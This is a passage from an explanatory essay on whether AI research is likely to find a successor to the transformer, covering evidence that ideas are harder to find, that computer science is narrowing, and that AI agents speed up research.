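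A replacement may also not be ready when laboratories want one. The long gap after 1967 shows that a field can go decades without a method good enough to take over. Researchers then were much shorter of data and computing power than they are today, so a gap that long seems unlikely now. But Alexander is right only if a replacement arrives within months, so even a delay of five or ten years would make him wrong.

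Laboratories may also struggle to recognise the right proposal. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs was far larger in big models than in small ones, so a quick small-scale trial could reject a method that would prove better at large scale. Laboratories would be more likely to recognise a good proposal if they were already testing alternatives, as some are. Demis Hassabis says about half of Google DeepMind's effort goes into work other than scaling.

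### Ideas becoming harder to find

Economists have a general reason to expect breakthroughs to slow down. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared growth with research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady growth took more and more research. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the progress from a given amount of research has halved about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must grow by about 5.5 percent a year to keep progress steady.

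One likely cause is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. But economists dispute the finding. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) lists objections that the measurements are flawed, that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, or that new technologies have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. Other researchers have criticised these objections.

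AI shows a similar pattern, but much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses estimates that training methods have become roughly three times as efficient each year, while research effort, including people and computers for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year. At that pace, the total amount of research ever done doubles about every eight months. If ideas were no harder to find than before, this growth should have sharply accelerated progress, but the rate has stayed about steady.

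This is a good reason to expect slower progress if spending on research levels off. It is weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because the estimate combines every improvement in methods, from a new design to a better filter for training texts. Small improvements could be getting harder to find while large ones arrive at the same irregular intervals as before.

### Do breakthroughs use up the ideas around them?

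Lu and colleagues propose a different cause: a successful method draws researchers away from the ideas needed to develop its successor. This would also weaken Alexander's argument, which relies on laboratories having good alternatives available.

Lu and colleagues tested the idea on 7.18 million English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. A program picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract, meaning those that were frequent in that abstract but uncommon in others. They then counted how many papers had each keyword each year and calculated the Gini coefficient of those counts, a measure of inequality that economists often use for incomes. It is 0 if every keyword appears equally often and close to 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all appearances.

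The coefficient stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 within eight years. To illustrate the size of that change, if four keywords were used 100 times in total, counts of 10, 19, 30 and 41 would give a coefficient of 0.26, and counts of 6, 17, 32 and 45 would give 0.33. Attention has become more concentrated, but the less popular topics have not disappeared.

Researchers also moved into AI. The field's share of the papers rose from 40 percent in 2017 to more than 55 percent in 2025. Authors changed their main subfield 918,862 times, and 54 percent of those changes were moves into AI.

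Lu and colleagues tracked ideas by treating each noun as one idea. A noun counted as established if it appeared in at least ten papers in a year and at least ten the next, and as dead after three years without that status. New nouns became more common after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then less common. The number of active nouns grew towards a ceiling after each breakthrough and later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and more steeply after the transformer. Lu and colleagues report signs of another decline since LLMs took off, but say the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion.

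Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar narrowing by another method in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers. Computer-science papers had become more alike since 2015, when the data begin, which supports the claim that the field has narrowed. But the trend was almost a straight line and slowed slightly after 2021, which casts some doubt on the claim that each new breakthrough makes the field narrow faster.

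Neither result shows that transformers or LLMs are near a technical limit. Lu and colleagues measured what people wrote about, not how well any model performed. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026, after attention had been narrowing for years.

Nouns are also a rough substitute for ideas. This method could easily miss major ideas named with ordinary words, such as "attention", the transformer's central mechanism, and "chain of thought", a name for written-out reasoning. It also misses research that companies keep secret. The results for 2025 are unreliable because a noun can count as established that year only if it appears again in 2026, and the collection ends in December 2025.

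The comparison of successive breakthroughs rests on only three cases in computer science, though Lu and colleagues report the same cycle in structural biology. They write that the seeds of the next cycle are "almost certainly already in the field" and blame institutions for overlooking them. If so, the exhaustion need not be permanent, and funding a wider range of research could help end it.

### AI that does research

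The main reason to expect new ideas to come faster is that a laboratory able to run thousands of capable agents is no longer limited by how many researchers it can hire. AI companies make this argument, and their evidence comes mostly from measurements they made of their own systems.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how AI was speeding up the company's work. OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a more independent "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

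OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

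Anthropic published its own index the same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. According to the post, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A rise that large is unlikely to be only measurement error, but the index doesn't measure what the research discovered.

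Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to the judgement that a new idea requires. It compares Claude with the company's researchers at making decisions about AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. Choosing well between possible next steps is a research skill, but it is some way from thinking of a direction that nobody has considered.

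Some people expect AI to speed up its own development. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* reports on a 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, in which tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

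Companies may also choose to go slower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown the same weekend the company described its progress (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### Two research questions that agents could not answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without relying on a company's own ratings. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent could not look up the findings. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, and the team that had spent months on that question later graded the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission.

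One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most of those surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

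The research went much worse. The two agents began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added qualifications and kept the same approach. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

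The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One objected that, after trying a few signals without success, the agent concluded that none could work. A repeat of that project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways.

This is stronger evidence about research than a count of completed tasks, but it covers only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had been known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and they disclose this. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research.

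The agents could propose sensible ideas, but they lacked the ability that matters most for a new paradigm, which is to step back and find a different idea when one fails. Better training may fix this, and newer models may already do better. AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, so developers might use AI reviews to train agents. But the AI reviewers rejected every draft in the agents' own checks, and nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

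### How strong the feedback is

If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, progress could accelerate without more people or computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates whether this is happening, using points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Suppose a new model is one point better than the last and raises research productivity by 15 percent. On the paper's assumptions, methods also become about 15 percent more efficient, which makes the next model about one point better (0.15 × 6.5). Each gain therefore leads to another of about the same size. If productivity rises by only 9 percent, the first one-point gain leads to a gain of about 0.6 of a point, then about 0.3, and the extra progress shrinks toward zero.

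The threshold is therefore about 15 percent per point, and the paper's rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 percent. That estimate comes from an Anthropic survey in which staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave programmers almost no benefit, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make staff about nine times as productive. According to the paper, even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

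The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. The calculation assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year, but Anson Ho's best guess is ten times. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent, so feedback of 9 percent would be strong enough. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the paper finds that the benefit per point has been rising. It is reasonable to conclude that nobody has shown a self-sustaining acceleration, but not that one is far off.

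### Faster refinement or new paradigms

Nearly all of this evidence concerns work within the current paradigm. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts, for example at making the training of a small language model more efficient. In each, the agent had a fixed metric to improve. The papers the agents failed on were also ordinary conference submissions, and few such submissions start a new paradigm.

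Agents can make rapid progress where results are quick and cheap to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that they will help more with work such as making a finished model run faster than with designing new architectures, which are expensive to test. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that cost $50 million each, and agents can improve only one. Even if they cut that part's cost to nothing, the run would still cost $50 million, so efficiency can't more than double until someone improves the other part.

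AI has also made progress in mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that uses a language model to propose programs and searches for better versions of them. Its developers reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. But software could score every program AlphaEvolve proposed, whereas a laboratory can confirm that a new learning method will beat transformers at a thousand times the scale only by training the large model.

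Evidence from other sciences is discouraging so far. Castellacci and colleagues cite an analysis of 2.1 million preprints in which researchers who used LLMs produced 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background, with no similar gain in novelty. In another analysis they cite, of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, AI use was associated with more papers and citations for individual researchers but reduced the range of topics studied by 4.6 percent. Most of these papers came from people using AI as a tool, before the agents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what a more independent system might find.

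Refinement could still lead to a new paradigm by accident. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that an agent trying only to improve a benchmark score might discover a method that lets a model learn from very little data and keep updating its weights during use. That would be close to what Sutskever and Sutton are looking for. A company's count of agent workdays would not show the discovery, but other laboratories would probably adopt the method once they learned of it.
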